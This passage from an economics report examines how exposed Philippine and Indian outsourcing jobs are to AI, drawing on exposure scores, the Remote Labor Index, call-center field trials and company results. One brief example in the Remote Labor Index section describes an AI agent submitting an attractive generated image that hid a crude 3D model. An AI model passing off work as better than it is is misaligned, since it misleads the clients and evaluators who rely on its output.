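More recent scores rate tasks directly. The most widely used comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI. Human raters and a language model judged whether access to AI would at least halve the time each task takes without making the result worse. By this measure, about 80 percent of American workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent have at least half.

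*AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reviews how these ratings have since been used and tested. Policy studies still use them, although they describe the models of early 2023. When other researchers had three 2026 models apply the same rubric, average exposure differed between the models by a factor of 3.6. Another group compared a decade of exposure measures and found weak, sometimes negative, correlations between them. A combination of five measures explained about 30 percent of the variation in unemployment risk between occupations, much more than any one alone.

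In the 2026 test, the raters disagreed most about supervisors and about work that mixes physical and mental tasks, while their results were more consistent for purely language-based work. Call-center jobs are close to this, so their high exposure is probably one of the more dependable results. Team leaders, trainers and quality reviewers at call centers are harder to classify.

The ILO measures exposure to generative AI on its own scale, which has several levels. In a brief on the Philippines, reported in BusinessWorld's *PHL topped ASEAN in GenAI vulnerability* (2026), it found that 27.2 percent of workers, or 12.7 million people, have some exposure, but only 3.6 percent are at the highest level. For Southeast Asia as a whole, ILO (2026) puts the two shares at 22.9 and 3.3 percent. The Philippine figure of 27.2 percent covers exposure at any level, while the 27 percent in the table above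 covers only highly exposed jobs that AI is unlikely to complement.

The ILO's 3.6 percent is about 1.7 million people, close to the number in call-center and business-process work. The match is probably a coincidence, because the ILO scored every occupation, including clerks in banks and government offices.

### Giving AI agents real projects

A more direct approach is to give AI the work and see whether a client would accept the result. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, did this with 240 freelance projects. Most came from professionals on Upwork, an online freelance marketplace, who sold the researchers samples of jobs they had already completed. Each project consists of the client's brief, any files the client supplied, and the professional's finished work. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

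An AI agent receives the brief and the files and has to produce the finished work without asking questions. Three people then decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. The evaluators agreed 94 percent of the time. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had a pass rate of 2.5 percent. About 46 percent of the agents' submissions were poor and 36 percent were incomplete. Some were eight-second videos when the client wanted eight minutes. Less than eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement reported a pass rate of 41.3 percent for that model, about twice the next-best result in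 its table.

Better models account for only part of the rise to 15.8 percent. Each agent in that round could also work for up to 24 hours on a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticized its drafts until they improved. An outsourcing client could set up the same arrangement, so the higher figure is more relevant to outsourcing.

The projects in Mazeika and colleagues' study only partly resemble the outsourced work that the Philippines and India sell. The study excludes all customer service and technical support. It also excludes work that requires conversation with the client, teamwork or access to the client's live systems, which makes up a large part of both countries' industries. Human resources, project management and software testing are missing for similar reasons. The final set has no accounting and bookkeeping projects, although these services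 are the largest named category in India's back-office exports.

The remaining projects are largely design and media work, such as video, graphics, game development, architectural drawings and audio. Animation and game development bring in about half a percent of the Philippine industry's revenue. The categories closest to back-office work are data entry and transcription, data extraction, data analysis, market research and translation. AI agents' early successes included writing, data retrieval and code for interactive charts, which suggests that they do better on office work than they do on average. The researchers also excluded most writing projects because AI could already do many of them, which lowers the average score further.

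An agent that can finish 11 hours of design work may not be able to handle a 12-minute billing call. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success on these projects did not fall as the time a human would need rose. Agents failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, though they could write hours' worth of code in minutes. Calls also have features that no project in the index has. The customer may be angry or confused and may change the request halfway through, and the agent has to look up an account and sometimes decide whether to make an exception. The share of calls that AI could take may therefore be higher or lower than the 41.3 percent automation rate.

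The index provides some evidence about the cost of checking AI's work, the v in the previous section's formula. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace the human evaluators, but it passed 17.9 percent of one model's projects, whereas people had passed 6.25 percent. In one case the AI submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude, and an evaluator had to open the 3D file to notice. If offshore firms sell the checking of AI output, they would need this sort of skill, which takes more training than comparing an invoice with a purchase order.

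In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the index and two similar tests for the research group Epoch AI. They expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on these tests improve, but warn that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole profession.

### From a score to a job

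Exposure scores don't account for whether employers have adopted AI, so the ILO treats exposure and adoption as separate questions. According to eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, an ILO report on Southeast Asia found comparatively little use of generative AI in office and administrative jobs despite their high exposure. It also found that employment in highly exposed occupations was still growing. Researchers have to match the scores with later data to learn whether exposure has begun to affect people, as a University of the Philippines study does for wages and jobs.

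These estimates also leave out prices. A customer service agent in Ohio and one in Manila get the same score, although in the earlier example software at $3 a query would undercut only the first. The Remote Labor Index records what each project cost, but its automation rate ignores the cost of the AI agent. In the first round, an attempt cost $2.34 on average. For Claude Fable 5, the budget went up to $150 per project, compared with a median of $200 for the same work done by a human. A freelancer in a low-wage country might well charge less than $150.

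Scores are also based on a fixed list of tasks, so they can capture the work AI takes over but not the work it creates. Lund and colleagues point out that O*NET has no separate category even for people who label training data. A Filipino worker who moves from answering calls to reviewing a chatbot's answers may leave an exposed occupation for one that isn't in the database.

The hardest problem for these two countries is that O*NET describes American jobs. Cucio and Hennig assume that an occupation has the same tasks everywhere, but they cite research suggesting that some occupations in developing countries involve more routine work. If so, Philippine jobs are more exposed to AI than they estimate, or AI complements them less, and they call their figures conservative. Offshoring probably causes a similar error, because companies tend to send the simpler calls to Manila while the job title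 stays the same.

The bias could also run the other way. Some Philippine teams now handle complicated health insurance claims or fraud cases, which demand more judgment than the average American customer service job. The labor force survey may classify both an agent who resets passwords and one who sorts out a rejected hospital claim as "contact center information clerks", so both jobs would get the same score.

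## Experiments with call-center workers and applicants

Exposure scores rate tasks only in theory, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out customer service. Field experiments test call-center work more directly. A company gives software to some of its workers, or uses it with some of its customers or job applicants, and researchers compare the results with those for everyone else. Two of the most informative studies took place largely in the Philippines.

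### A chat assistant for support agents

In a study published in final form in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large American maker of business software. The customers were small businesses in the United States, and half of the chats concerned payroll, tax or account access. About 89 percent of the agents worked outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines, and some worked for outsourcing firms rather than the software company.

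The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies, along with links to the company's technical documents. It showed these suggestions only to the agent, who could send, edit or ignore them. The developer had further trained one of OpenAI's GPT models on past chats, labeled by how each one ended and whether a top performer had handled it. The suggestions therefore tended to resemble what the best agents would have written.

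The company rolled out the tool gradually and not at random. Each agent first had to take a three-hour online course taught by only two people, and the company had bought a limited number of licenses. Managers also tried to avoid sending a whole team to the same course, since customers would have had to wait. The share of the average team with the tool rose from about 5 percent in October 2020 to about 70 percent in January 2021. Teammates doing the same job often got it months apart, so the agents still waiting can serve as a comparison group.

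Suppose Ana gets the tool in November and her teammate Ben gets it in February. (The people and numbers are invented.) Between October and December, Ana goes from 2.0 resolved queries an hour to 2.5, and Ben goes from 1.8 to 2.0. Ben's gain of 0.2 can't come from the tool. It probably reflects something that affected both of them, such as an easier season, so subtracting it from Ana's 0.5 leaves 0.3 as the effect of the tool. Economists call this a difference-in-differences. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did the same for all agents and months at once, with a regression:

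resolved queries per hour = agent effect + month effect + tenure effect + β × (1 with the tool, 0 without)

The agent effect captures lasting differences between people, the month effect captures changes that affected everybody, and the tenure effect captures improvement with experience. β is the effect of the tool after accounting for these. Agents who eventually got the tool were already better than those who never did, resolving 2.0 queries an hour against 1.7. The estimated gain from the tool is 15 percent, or 0.30 queries an hour on top of 1.97. Without the agent and tenure effects, the estimate would be 24 percent.

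The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel without the tool, which would be wrong if managers picked agents who were about to improve. To check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the date on which anyone on an agent's team first got the tool, which depends less on the individual, and found a larger gain of 0.55. A pilot in August 2020 had also assigned the tool at random among about 50 workers. They couldn't tell who had been in the control group, so they compared the 22 agents who got the tool with all their untreated colleagues and found a similar gain. These checks are weaker than a large randomized trial, but they don't suggest that 15 percent is too high. A bigger limitation for studying outsourcing is that the subcontractors did not consistently record whether queries were resolved, so the 15 percent comes from only part of the workforce.

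The gain came partly from shorter chats, with the average length falling by 3.7 minutes from 43 minutes, and partly from agents handling more chats at once. The share of queries resolved and customer satisfaction barely changed. Telephone agents take one call at a time, so only the time saved per conversation would carry over to voice work. An 8.5 percent cut in handling time allows about 9 percent more calls an hour, which is probably a better guess for a phone team than 15 percent.

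### Who gains from the assistant

With the tool, the least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36 percent more queries an hour. The most skilled fifth resolved no more than before. They handled slightly more chats but resolved a slightly smaller share, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Agents in their first month resolved 0.7 more queries an hour, while those with more than a year of experience gained nothing. New agents who had the tool from the start resolved 2.5 queries an hour after two months, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach.

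Agents followed 38 percent of the AI's suggestions on average. Productivity rose about 10 percent for the fifth of agents who followed them least and close to 25 percent for the fifth who followed them most, although agents who follow advice may differ in other ways. The suggestions helped most with moderately rare problems, where they cut chat time by 14 percent, compared with 10 percent on everyday payroll and account questions, which agents already know how to handle.

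The tool's occasional outages offer a rough test of whether agents learned from it or just copied its suggestions. During outages, agents who had used the tool for a few months finished chats faster than they had before they got it, and the longer they had used it, the larger the gain. Agents who had mostly ignored the suggestions showed no such improvement. Outages were rare and the estimates are noisy, but the results suggest that workers keep some of the skill when the tool is unavailable.

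Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured the improvement in agents' English by having a language model score their writing from 1 to 5, separately for clarity and for how much it read like a native American speaker's. Both scores rose, even though most agents had started above 4, and the agents with the weakest English improved most. This is good for individual Filipino agents, but the benefit to the Philippines is less clear. The country wins contracts partly on its English, and a client could give the same tool to agents in a cheaper country where people write English less well.

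Customers also became more polite, and their requests to speak to a manager fell by almost 25 percent. Among agents with less than six months on the job, turnover was about 10 percentage points lower with the tool, compared with a usual rate of 25 percent. The turnover finding is the weakest of the main results because each agent quits only once, so the researchers could not compare the same agent with and without the tool. The company may also have given its limited licenses to agents it expected to stay.

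### Smaller gains in simpler chats

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, ran a randomized trial of a similar tool in early 2024. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 agents with less than a year of experience who handled returns, refunds and similar complaints on Alibaba's Taobao shopping site. About half got an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution.

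Agents with the assistant identified the problem 7.9 percent faster, but the whole chat became only 1.1 percent shorter. Ratings rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale, and customers came back with the same problem just as often. The effect was small partly because agents used a suggestion in only about a fifth of their chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using suggestions in every chat would have shortened chats by about 4 percent, still far less than the effect Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. The Taobao chats averaged under eight minutes, and company rules fixed what an agent could offer, so better wording could not get a customer a refund the rules didn't allow. Much of the customer service that Philippine firms sell to retailers and banks also follows a client's rules, so the 15 percent gain measured in technical support may overstate what an assistant adds there.

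The weakest agents again gained most. Ratings rose by 0.81 points for agents who had started in the lowest fifth and fell by 0.28 for those in the highest fifth. Customers of the top agents also came back slightly more often. Ni and colleagues found that once the top agents had the tool, they spent more time in other chats and kept customers waiting. I would be cautious about the size of the gap between the two groups, though.

 

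Agents who rank in the bottom fifth after one month have often had a bad month and would recover without the tool. The ratings of those who got the tool rose from 2.18 to 2.98, almost exactly the estimated effect, which leaves very little of the rise to be explained by recovery. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their data for the same problem and found no strong sign of it.

### When the AI answers the customer

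In August 2024, Alibaba tested software that handles the chat itself. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats. The company randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise the AI on standard problems while answering all other chats themselves. The remaining 345 answered all their chats themselves. A monitoring program passed a chat to the supervisor when the AI got stuck or the customer became upset, and supervisors could also step in on their own.

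On the standard problems, chats became 16.8 percent shorter and ratings fell by 0.41 points on the five-point scale. Customers came back with the same problem about as often as before. Ratings of the workers' other chats rose by 0.09 points, apparently because the workers had more attention to give them. Across all chats, the time saved was 3.2 percent, with no clear change in ratings.

Wang and colleagues then split the AI's chats by how they went and matched each with a similar chat that a person had handled from start to finish.

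| How the AI's chat went | Share of chats | Length | Rating (1 to 5) | Customer returned within a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35% | −65% | −0.86 | no clear change |
| Monitor flagged a problem the AI couldn't solve | 44% | +19% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Monitor flagged an upset customer | 9% | +41% | −0.93 | +6 points |
| Supervisor stepped in unprompted | 12% | +10% | −0.52 | −3 points (weak evidence) |

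The chats in these rows were not randomly assigned. The AI finished the ones that went smoothly, and a person would probably have handled many of those quickly too, so the 65 percent figure is likely too high. This selection does not as easily explain the drop in ratings. Customers whose problems the AI handled alone were no more likely to come back, but they liked the service much less, and Wang and colleagues suspect the reason is how the AI communicates.

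The results for upset customers matter most for the idea that offshore agents will move into supervising AI. By the time the monitor called for help, the customer had usually been annoyed for a while. Workers wrote fewer messages and made less effort to find a solution in these chats than in others they took over, and the outcome was worse on every measure. Supervisors who stepped in earlier did better. If agents are left mostly with chats that the software has already handled badly, their work will be harder than it is now, and call centers may struggle to keep them.

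Only about 6 percent of chats were standard enough for the software, so it finished about 2 percent of all chats without help. Fin's average two years later was 76 percent. That figure comes from a vendor rather than a trial and covers different customers, but the gap suggests that the 2024 results have quickly become outdated.

More recently, *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026), written by a company's engineers, compared customers' satisfaction with five AI agents and with expert human agents. In four of the five uses, the AI's satisfaction score was within about 1 to 10 points of the humans' score. In the fifth, which served customers with overdue loans, it was 23.6 points lower. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, cite an experiment on debt collection calls that also found AI less effective than people. Debt collection may therefore stay with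 human agents longer than refunds do.

### An AI that interviews applicants

Jabarian and Henkel ran their own experiment on applicants for call-center jobs with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that belongs to Teleperformance, one of the largest outsourcers. Between March and June 2025, PSG received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines that paid 16,000 to 25,000 pesos a month (about $280 to $435). Of these, 67,056 were eligible. A computer assigned 40,103 of them to an interview with an AI voice agent, 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter, and 13,396 to a group that could choose between the two.

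The AI did the work of a recruiter, not a call-center agent, and interviewed applicants by voice. Recruiting is also back-office work that Philippine firms sell. The AI told applicants at the start of the call that it was an AI, then followed the same guide as the human recruiters, with up to 14 topics and follow-up questions. Applicants also took a test of English and reasoning. A human recruiter then reviewed each applicant's interview and test and decided whether to make an offer.

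| Of every 1,000 applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 87 | 97 | +12% |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 | +18% |
| Still employed after a month | 46 | 54 | +17% |

The differences are statistically significant but come to about ten people in a thousand. PSG's recruiters had not expected these results. In a survey, 61 percent predicted that the AI would conduct worse interviews and 48 percent predicted lower retention.

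The most likely reason is that the AI was more thorough. It covered 6.8 topics on average, while recruiters covered 5.5 and more often cut interviews short. Recruiters may also have judged the AI's interviews more leniently than their own, since they scored them slightly higher even though the applicants' test scores were no better. But leniency alone would have led to weaker hires. Of the applicants who accepted an offer, 60 percent of those interviewed by the AI were still employed after a month, compared with 57 percent of those interviewed by recruiters. A revised version of *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) also reports that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

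Of the applicants who made a choice, 78 percent chose the AI interviewer. They may have done so more for convenience than because they preferred it, since the AI could call at any hour, including right after the invitation. Those who chose it had somewhat lower test scores than those who asked for a person. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally overall but found the AI less natural. About 3 percent of those interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6 percent of those interviewed by human recruiters, though few people answered that survey.

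The AI broke down in 7 percent of interviews, and in another 5 percent the applicant refused to keep talking to it. It reached applicants sooner, but recruiters then took longer to get to the recordings. Among people hired remotely, the median wait between interview and decision was 6.7 days with the AI and 2.6 days without, so the whole process took 22 days with the AI instead of 19.

The savings per interview were also modest. Jabarian and Henkel put the cost of a human interview in a low-wage country at $2.48 and an AI interview at $1.30 to $3.03, depending on the vendor's price. These figures are adjusted estimates, not the firm's accounts. At the top price, the AI costs more than a Filipino recruiter. In a high-wage country, where they estimate that a human interview costs $6.37, the AI is cheaper at any of these prices. This fits the earlier point that low pay protects offshore workers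 only until software prices fall far enough.

PSG supplied the data but had no part in the analysis, and the researchers registered the trial the day before it began. After it ended, Jabarian took an unpaid post as PSG's chief AI economist. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, he cautions that voice AI for now suits jobs with many applicants and structured interviews, conditions that entry-level call-center hiring meets.

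### Jobs, prices and time

None of these trials can show what happens to total employment, because they compare workers or applicants inside one company, and anything that affects both groups equally drops out of the comparison. If the software company in the first study had used the tool to cut jobs across its whole support staff, the study's control for month would have removed that cut from the estimates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the company could have answered the same queries with 12 percent fewer working hours, but they did not observe whether it did.

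High turnover makes staff cuts easy to miss. Jabarian and Henkel cite an estimate that up to 60 percent of American call-center workers leave each year, with similar figures for the Philippines. At that rate, a company could shrink its staff by 12 percent in about two and a half months by not replacing people who leave, without laying off any agent in an experiment. A better interviewer doesn't create jobs either. If a client wants 500 agents, a higher offer rate means the recruiter can fill those jobs from fewer applicants.

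Some of the conversations AI handles would not otherwise have gone to a human agent. In the online-retail experiments in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), the platform used its limited number of human agents mainly for problems after a sale, and shoppers who asked about its own products before buying had been getting an automatic reply. A chatbot that answers these shoppers adds service without taking chats from agents. An exporting country therefore can't tell from the number of conversations an AI handles in a trial how many its workers would otherwise have had.

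The researchers didn't see contract prices, so the trials don't measure pass-through. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no pay records either. Managers told them that bonuses made up roughly 20 to 40 percent of a typical agent's take-home pay and had probably risen with the tool. The managers added that companies tend to raise bonus targets when too many agents meet them.

The trials were also short. Alibaba's lasted four weeks and 17 days, and each ended when the company gave the software to everyone. Jabarian and Henkel followed new hires for a month. Even Brynjolfsson and colleagues had few observations beyond the fifth month. Their assistant learned from the best agents' chats, and the researchers worry that the next version will have less to learn from if those agents stop working out their own answers. The best agents came to rely on the assistant as much as everyone else did, but the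 study had too little later data to show whether this problem arises.

The most cited study tested the oldest software. Fewer than a third of its agents received the assistant, most of them in late 2020 or early 2021, about two years before ChatGPT. It offered no suggestion in 30 to 40 percent of their chats. Alibaba developed its two systems in 2023 and 2024, and the voice agent dates from early 2025. A newer model would probably give better suggestions, but a client may no longer want them for a human agent, because the software can handle the whole chat. The 15 percent gain measures how much more a person can do with help, so it is a poor guide to how many queries will still reach a person.

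## Company records of AI in call centers and back offices

Field trials last a few weeks or months, but companies have used AI in customer service for years and publish selected results. Several of these companies also sell the software. Readers will understand their claims better if they first know how each tool changes a working day.

### Inside a customer call

In an invented example, an agent in Manila spends 12 minutes on a billing call: one confirming who is calling, two finding out what went wrong, three searching for the answer, four explaining it and correcting the bill, and two writing notes after the caller hangs up. Call centers now use AI at all these stages, but it saves much more time at some than at others.

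Most callers reach a self-service bot first. Older phone menus and chatbots followed fixed scripts. A current voice agent transcribes the caller's words, gives the text to a language model along with the company's help pages and the customer's records, and reads the answer aloud in a synthetic voice. Some newer models work with speech directly, which shortens the pause before each reply. If the company has connected the voice agent to its billing system, it can correct the bill. A call that ends there uses none of the 12 minutes, and even if the call goes on to a person, the bot may still save the first three, provided the person doesn't ask the same questions again.

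Routing software then picks the agent, using the caller's stated reason, language and account history to predict which team can solve the problem. It saves time only when the call would otherwise have gone to the wrong team, because it avoids a wasted conversation with the first agent and a second identity check.

During the call, live suggestions like those in the technical support study shorten the three minutes of searching and, in a chat, the typing. Summarizing software shortens the two minutes of note-taking. It drafts the notes from the transcript and picks the category code, and the agent checks and corrects the draft. If suggestions halve the search time and a summary takes 30 seconds to check, the call drops from 12 minutes to nine. That estimate is generous, since the technical support study measured a saving of under 9 percent, but even with the larger saving every call would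 need an agent.

Accent-conversion software changes an agent's pronunciation as she speaks and keeps the rest of her voice. Teleperformance, now called TP, invested $13 million in one supplier, Sanas, in early 2025 and began using its software with agents in India. The software saves only the seconds that callers and agents spend repeating themselves. Its main effect is on where clients send the work, since agents in Hyderabad or Nairobi, as well as in Manila, can now have an accent that Americans follow easily.

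Call-center reviewers used to listen to a small sample of each agent's calls and fill in a scorecard. Quality-scoring software can now transcribe every call and check whether the agent verified the caller, read out the required warning and solved the problem. Call centers then need fewer reviewers, and reviewing is one of the better jobs that agents get promoted into. Agents also lose some privacy, because reviewers did not hear most of their calls before.

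### Claims and invoices

American health insurers automated the easy claims long before language models. Rules engines compare the codes on a claim with the patient's policy and pay most routine claims without human review. Claims that reach a clerk in Manila or Chennai are often ones a rule rejected because a code is missing, the hospital has billed twice or the policy is unclear. The clerk finds the relevant dates and charges in the medical records, reads the policy, decides the claim or escalates it, and writes a letter.

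A language model can do most of the reading and writing in processing a health insurance claim, including extracting dates and charges from scanned records, finding the relevant policy clause, and drafting the decision and letter. The clerk still judges doubtful cases and gets missing records from hospitals. The law also reserves some decisions for people. Since January 2025, for example, California has required a licensed clinician to make any decision that treatment is not medically necessary. This protects the clinician's job but not the job of the clerk who prepares the file.

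To process an invoice, a clerk types in the supplier, amount and order number, compares the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, assigns the cost to an account and sends the invoice to a manager for approval. Older scanning software needed a template for each supplier's layout, so clerks typed in many invoices themselves. Language models can read unfamiliar layouts, which removes most of the typing, and can suggest the account. Mismatches take the longest to process. If the invoice lists 100 units and the warehouse received 90, somebody has to ask the warehouse and the supplier what happened. AI agents that can send emails and read the replies can now do some of this work, but a company that lets software approve payments gives fraudsters a new target.

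### What counts as resolved

Companies usually report automation as the percentage of queries closed without a human, but they measure this in several different ways. Containment, or deflection, counts every conversation that ends before it reaches a person. An automated resolution is supposed to mean that the software solved the problem, but most systems infer this from the customer's silence or have another model judge the transcript.

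In another invented example, 1,000 customers talk to a bot and 400 of them are transferred to a person, so the company can report 60 percent containment. Of the other 600, 420 got what they needed, 100 gave up, and 80 called back the next day and reached a person. The bot solved 42 percent of the problems. People handled 480 queries instead of 1,000, which cut human work by 52 percent, but about a fifth of that saving came from customers who never got an answer. The 80 repeat calls may also be counted as new queries in the next day's statistics. The Alibaba trials counted how many customers returned within a week, which catches repeat calls but misses customers who gave up or moved to a competitor.

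The share of conversations that software finishes also depends on which conversations are counted. A vendor may count only those its software took part in, which leaves out callers who went straight to a person. In Alibaba's 2024 trial, the software finished 35 percent of the chats it handled but only about 2 percent of all chats. Satisfaction scores are also incomplete, because they come only from customers who answer the survey.

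The share of queries that software removes is also larger than the share of minutes it saves, because software takes the easier queries. In the earlier example, where software resolves 76 of 100 billing queries, people still handle about 39. If those 39 take 18 minutes each and the average over all 100 is 12 minutes, the software has removed 61 percent of the queries but only 41 percent of the minutes.

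### The price of a resolved query

Cost per resolution has the same weakness. Vendors compare their fee with the average cost of a query handled by a person, although the software takes the short ones. The comparison also depends on whether the vendor charges for unresolved queries. Fin charges 99 cents for each query it resolves and nothing for the rest. Salesforce launched its customer service software, Agentforce, in 2024 at a list price of $2 per conversation, resolved or not, and has since added other ways to pay. The table applies both prices to 100 billing queries. It assumes the same success rate for both products and uses the earlier figure of $2.50 for a 12-minute query in Manila.

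| Cost of 100 billing queries | Every query takes 12 minutes | Queries left to people take 18 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in Manila alone | $250 | $250 |
| Software at $0.99 per resolution, plus agents | $173 | $212 |
| Software at $2 per conversation, plus agents | $298 | $337 |

At 99 cents per resolution, the software saves 31 percent compared with agents in Manila, but only 15 percent once the queries left for agents are harder. At $2 per conversation, it costs more than the agents it replaces. Neither comparison includes the cost of connecting the software to the client's systems and keeping its help pages accurate. Large clients negotiate discounts, so a big bank might pay well under either price.

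The Manila price is also a little uncertain. Manila Bulletin reports the call-center association's 2025 figure of 1.23 million pesos per worker. At that rate, 12 minutes cost about $2.13, instead of the $2.00 used here, before the client's own management costs. The association puts the Indian figure at about 1.85 million pesos, or $3.20 for 12 minutes. Indian firms' mix of work probably explains part of the difference, but on these numbers software has more room to undercut an agent in India than one in the Philippines.

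### Clients that cut support staff

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made the best-known claim. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time agents. It said customers finished in under two minutes instead of 11, and it expected $40 million more profit that year.

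At 11 minutes each, Klarna's 2.3 million chats would take about 420,000 hours, which is what some 2,600 agents work in a month. Klarna's figure of 700 agents is consistent with this only if each agent handled almost four chats at once, or if Klarna left out many chats that no person would have answered. Its $40 million profit estimate works out to $57,000 per agent, nearly three times what a Philippine outsourcer earns per worker. Much of the replaced work was therefore probably in more expensive places, or the estimate included more than wages.

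In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service. The company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. Klarna kept its AI assistant, though many reports called the change a reversal of its AI policy. That November Klarna estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than at its launch, and the company's need for human agents kept falling.

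Salesforce made a larger cut among its own employees. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that it had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents were handling so many conversations. The company said it had moved hundreds of the support workers to other jobs, such as sales. Benioff was also promoting Agentforce, the AI agent product that Salesforce sells.

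Salesforce has fewer support jobs after redesigning its own operations for AI, but it gives Philippine outsourcers milder advice. *Salesforce says AI will reshape PH BPO jobs* (Calimag, 2026) quotes the company's Southeast Asia head, Paul Carvouni, who expects AI to take over "menial" and repetitive tasks and leave people the harder ones. He added that outsourcers would have to redesign their operations rather than attach AI tools to existing ones.

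In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 redundancies in customer service and said a new voice bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank reversed its decision and apologized. It said it had wrongly judged the jobs redundant and offered the workers the choice to stay.

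The bank could have caught its staffing error with simple arithmetic. At 12 minutes a call, 2,000 calls a week take 400 hours, or about 11 full-time agents. Breaks, training and waiting time might raise that to 15 or 20, but it would reach 45 only if a call took about half an hour. Because the bank misjudged its staffing needs, the case is weak evidence about how well voice bots work. The jobs were also in Australia, where replacing a person saves more than it would in Manila.

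These cases drew attention partly because they were unusual. In an October 2025 Gartner survey of 321 customer service leaders, only a fifth said AI had led them to reduce the number of agents. Others may have shrunk their teams by leaving vacancies open.

### The large outsourcers

The companies that employ the call-center agents give a less dramatic account. Four of them have large workforces in the Philippines, India or both. The revenue figures below come from their latest results, except for TaskUs, whose figures are a quarter older, and Genpact, whose figures are a year older. Staff numbers are worldwide.

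| Company | Quarter | Revenue | Change on a year earlier | Staff, late 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP | July–September 2026 | €2.53 billion | −1.2% | nearly 500,000 |
| Concentrix | June–August 2026 | $2.45 billion | −1.2% | about 450,000 |
| TaskUs | April–June 2026 | $309 million | +5% | about 59,000 |
| Genpact | July–September 2025 | $1.29 billion | +6.6% | about 140,000 |

TP is the most informative of the four because it reports several kinds of work separately. According to TP's *2026 first half results* (2026), total revenue, excluding currency changes, fell 1.7 percent but would have risen 1.7 percent without "trust and safety", the review of online content for social media and other platforms. If that line was about a tenth of the company's revenue a year earlier, it must have shrunk by roughly a third. TP blames the decline on faster automation, which has reduced volumes, and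 tougher competition.

Content review is easier to automate than customer service because each item is a separate decision, no customer is waiting on the line, and the platforms have years of human decisions to train and test their own models on. The Philippine industry counts this work in its call-center and business-process segment, so losses in content review could weaken the "contact center" total even while telephone work holds steady.

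Customer care, TP's largest line, kept growing at a low single-digit rate. ABC Bourse's *TP ajuste son objectif de chiffre d'affaires 2026* (2026) reports strong double-digit growth in back-office work in the third quarter, although invoices and claims are among the tasks that language models do well. Clients may be hiring outsourcers to manage the automation of these processes. If so, some of this revenue is temporary and will shrink when the automated processes need fewer people.

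Even the growth in customer care may not mean more agents. Pay for full-time workers in Philippine call centers rose 3 to 5 percent in 2025, according to Manila Bulletin, so revenue growth of 1 or 2 percent could reflect higher prices for slightly fewer hours. Conversely, moving work offshore can reduce an outsourcer's revenue while adding work in the countries where it hires. If a job earns TP $40,000 a year in the United States but $20,000 in Manila, moving it would halve TP's revenue from that job while the Philippines gained nearly $20,000 in export receipts. TP cited faster offshoring as a cause of weak revenue in each of the first three quarters of 2026, and it singled out India and Egypt as growing in the first half.

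In July, TP expected its 2026 revenue to grow by 0 to 2 percent. By November, it expected a fall of 1.5 to 2.5 percent because content review was shrinking faster than planned, according to ABC Bourse's *TP (Ex Teleperformance)* (2026). TP kept its profit margin target. It booked €109 million of restructuring costs in the first half and expects its efficiency program to be saving €150 million to €170 million annually by the end of the year.

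TP counted about 1,400 AI projects in September, more than double the number a year earlier. More than 35 percent of its clients used at least one of its AI products. ABC Bourse notes that TP has not yet shown what these products contribute financially. A project may be a summarizing tool for one small team or a voice agent that answers millions of calls, so the count does little to help estimate the effect on jobs.

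StockStory's *CNXC Q3 Deep Dive* (2026) reports that Concentrix, an American outsourcer with a very large Philippine workforce, gets more than half of its revenue from business lines it launched in the past three years, and that those lines are growing 30 percent a year. Management links them to AI, but some could be ordinary work under a new name. If half of revenue grew 30 percent and the total fell 1.2 percent, the rest must have shrunk by about 20 percent. Some clients presumably moved from the old services to the new ones, so the decline reflects a change in the work as well as a loss of it.

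Concentrix also cites large technology clients cutting back customer support and other clients moving work offshore. It calls both pressures temporary and expects them to fade by the second half of next year. Investors have been less patient, valuing the company at about $1.5 billion after the results, less than two months of its revenue.

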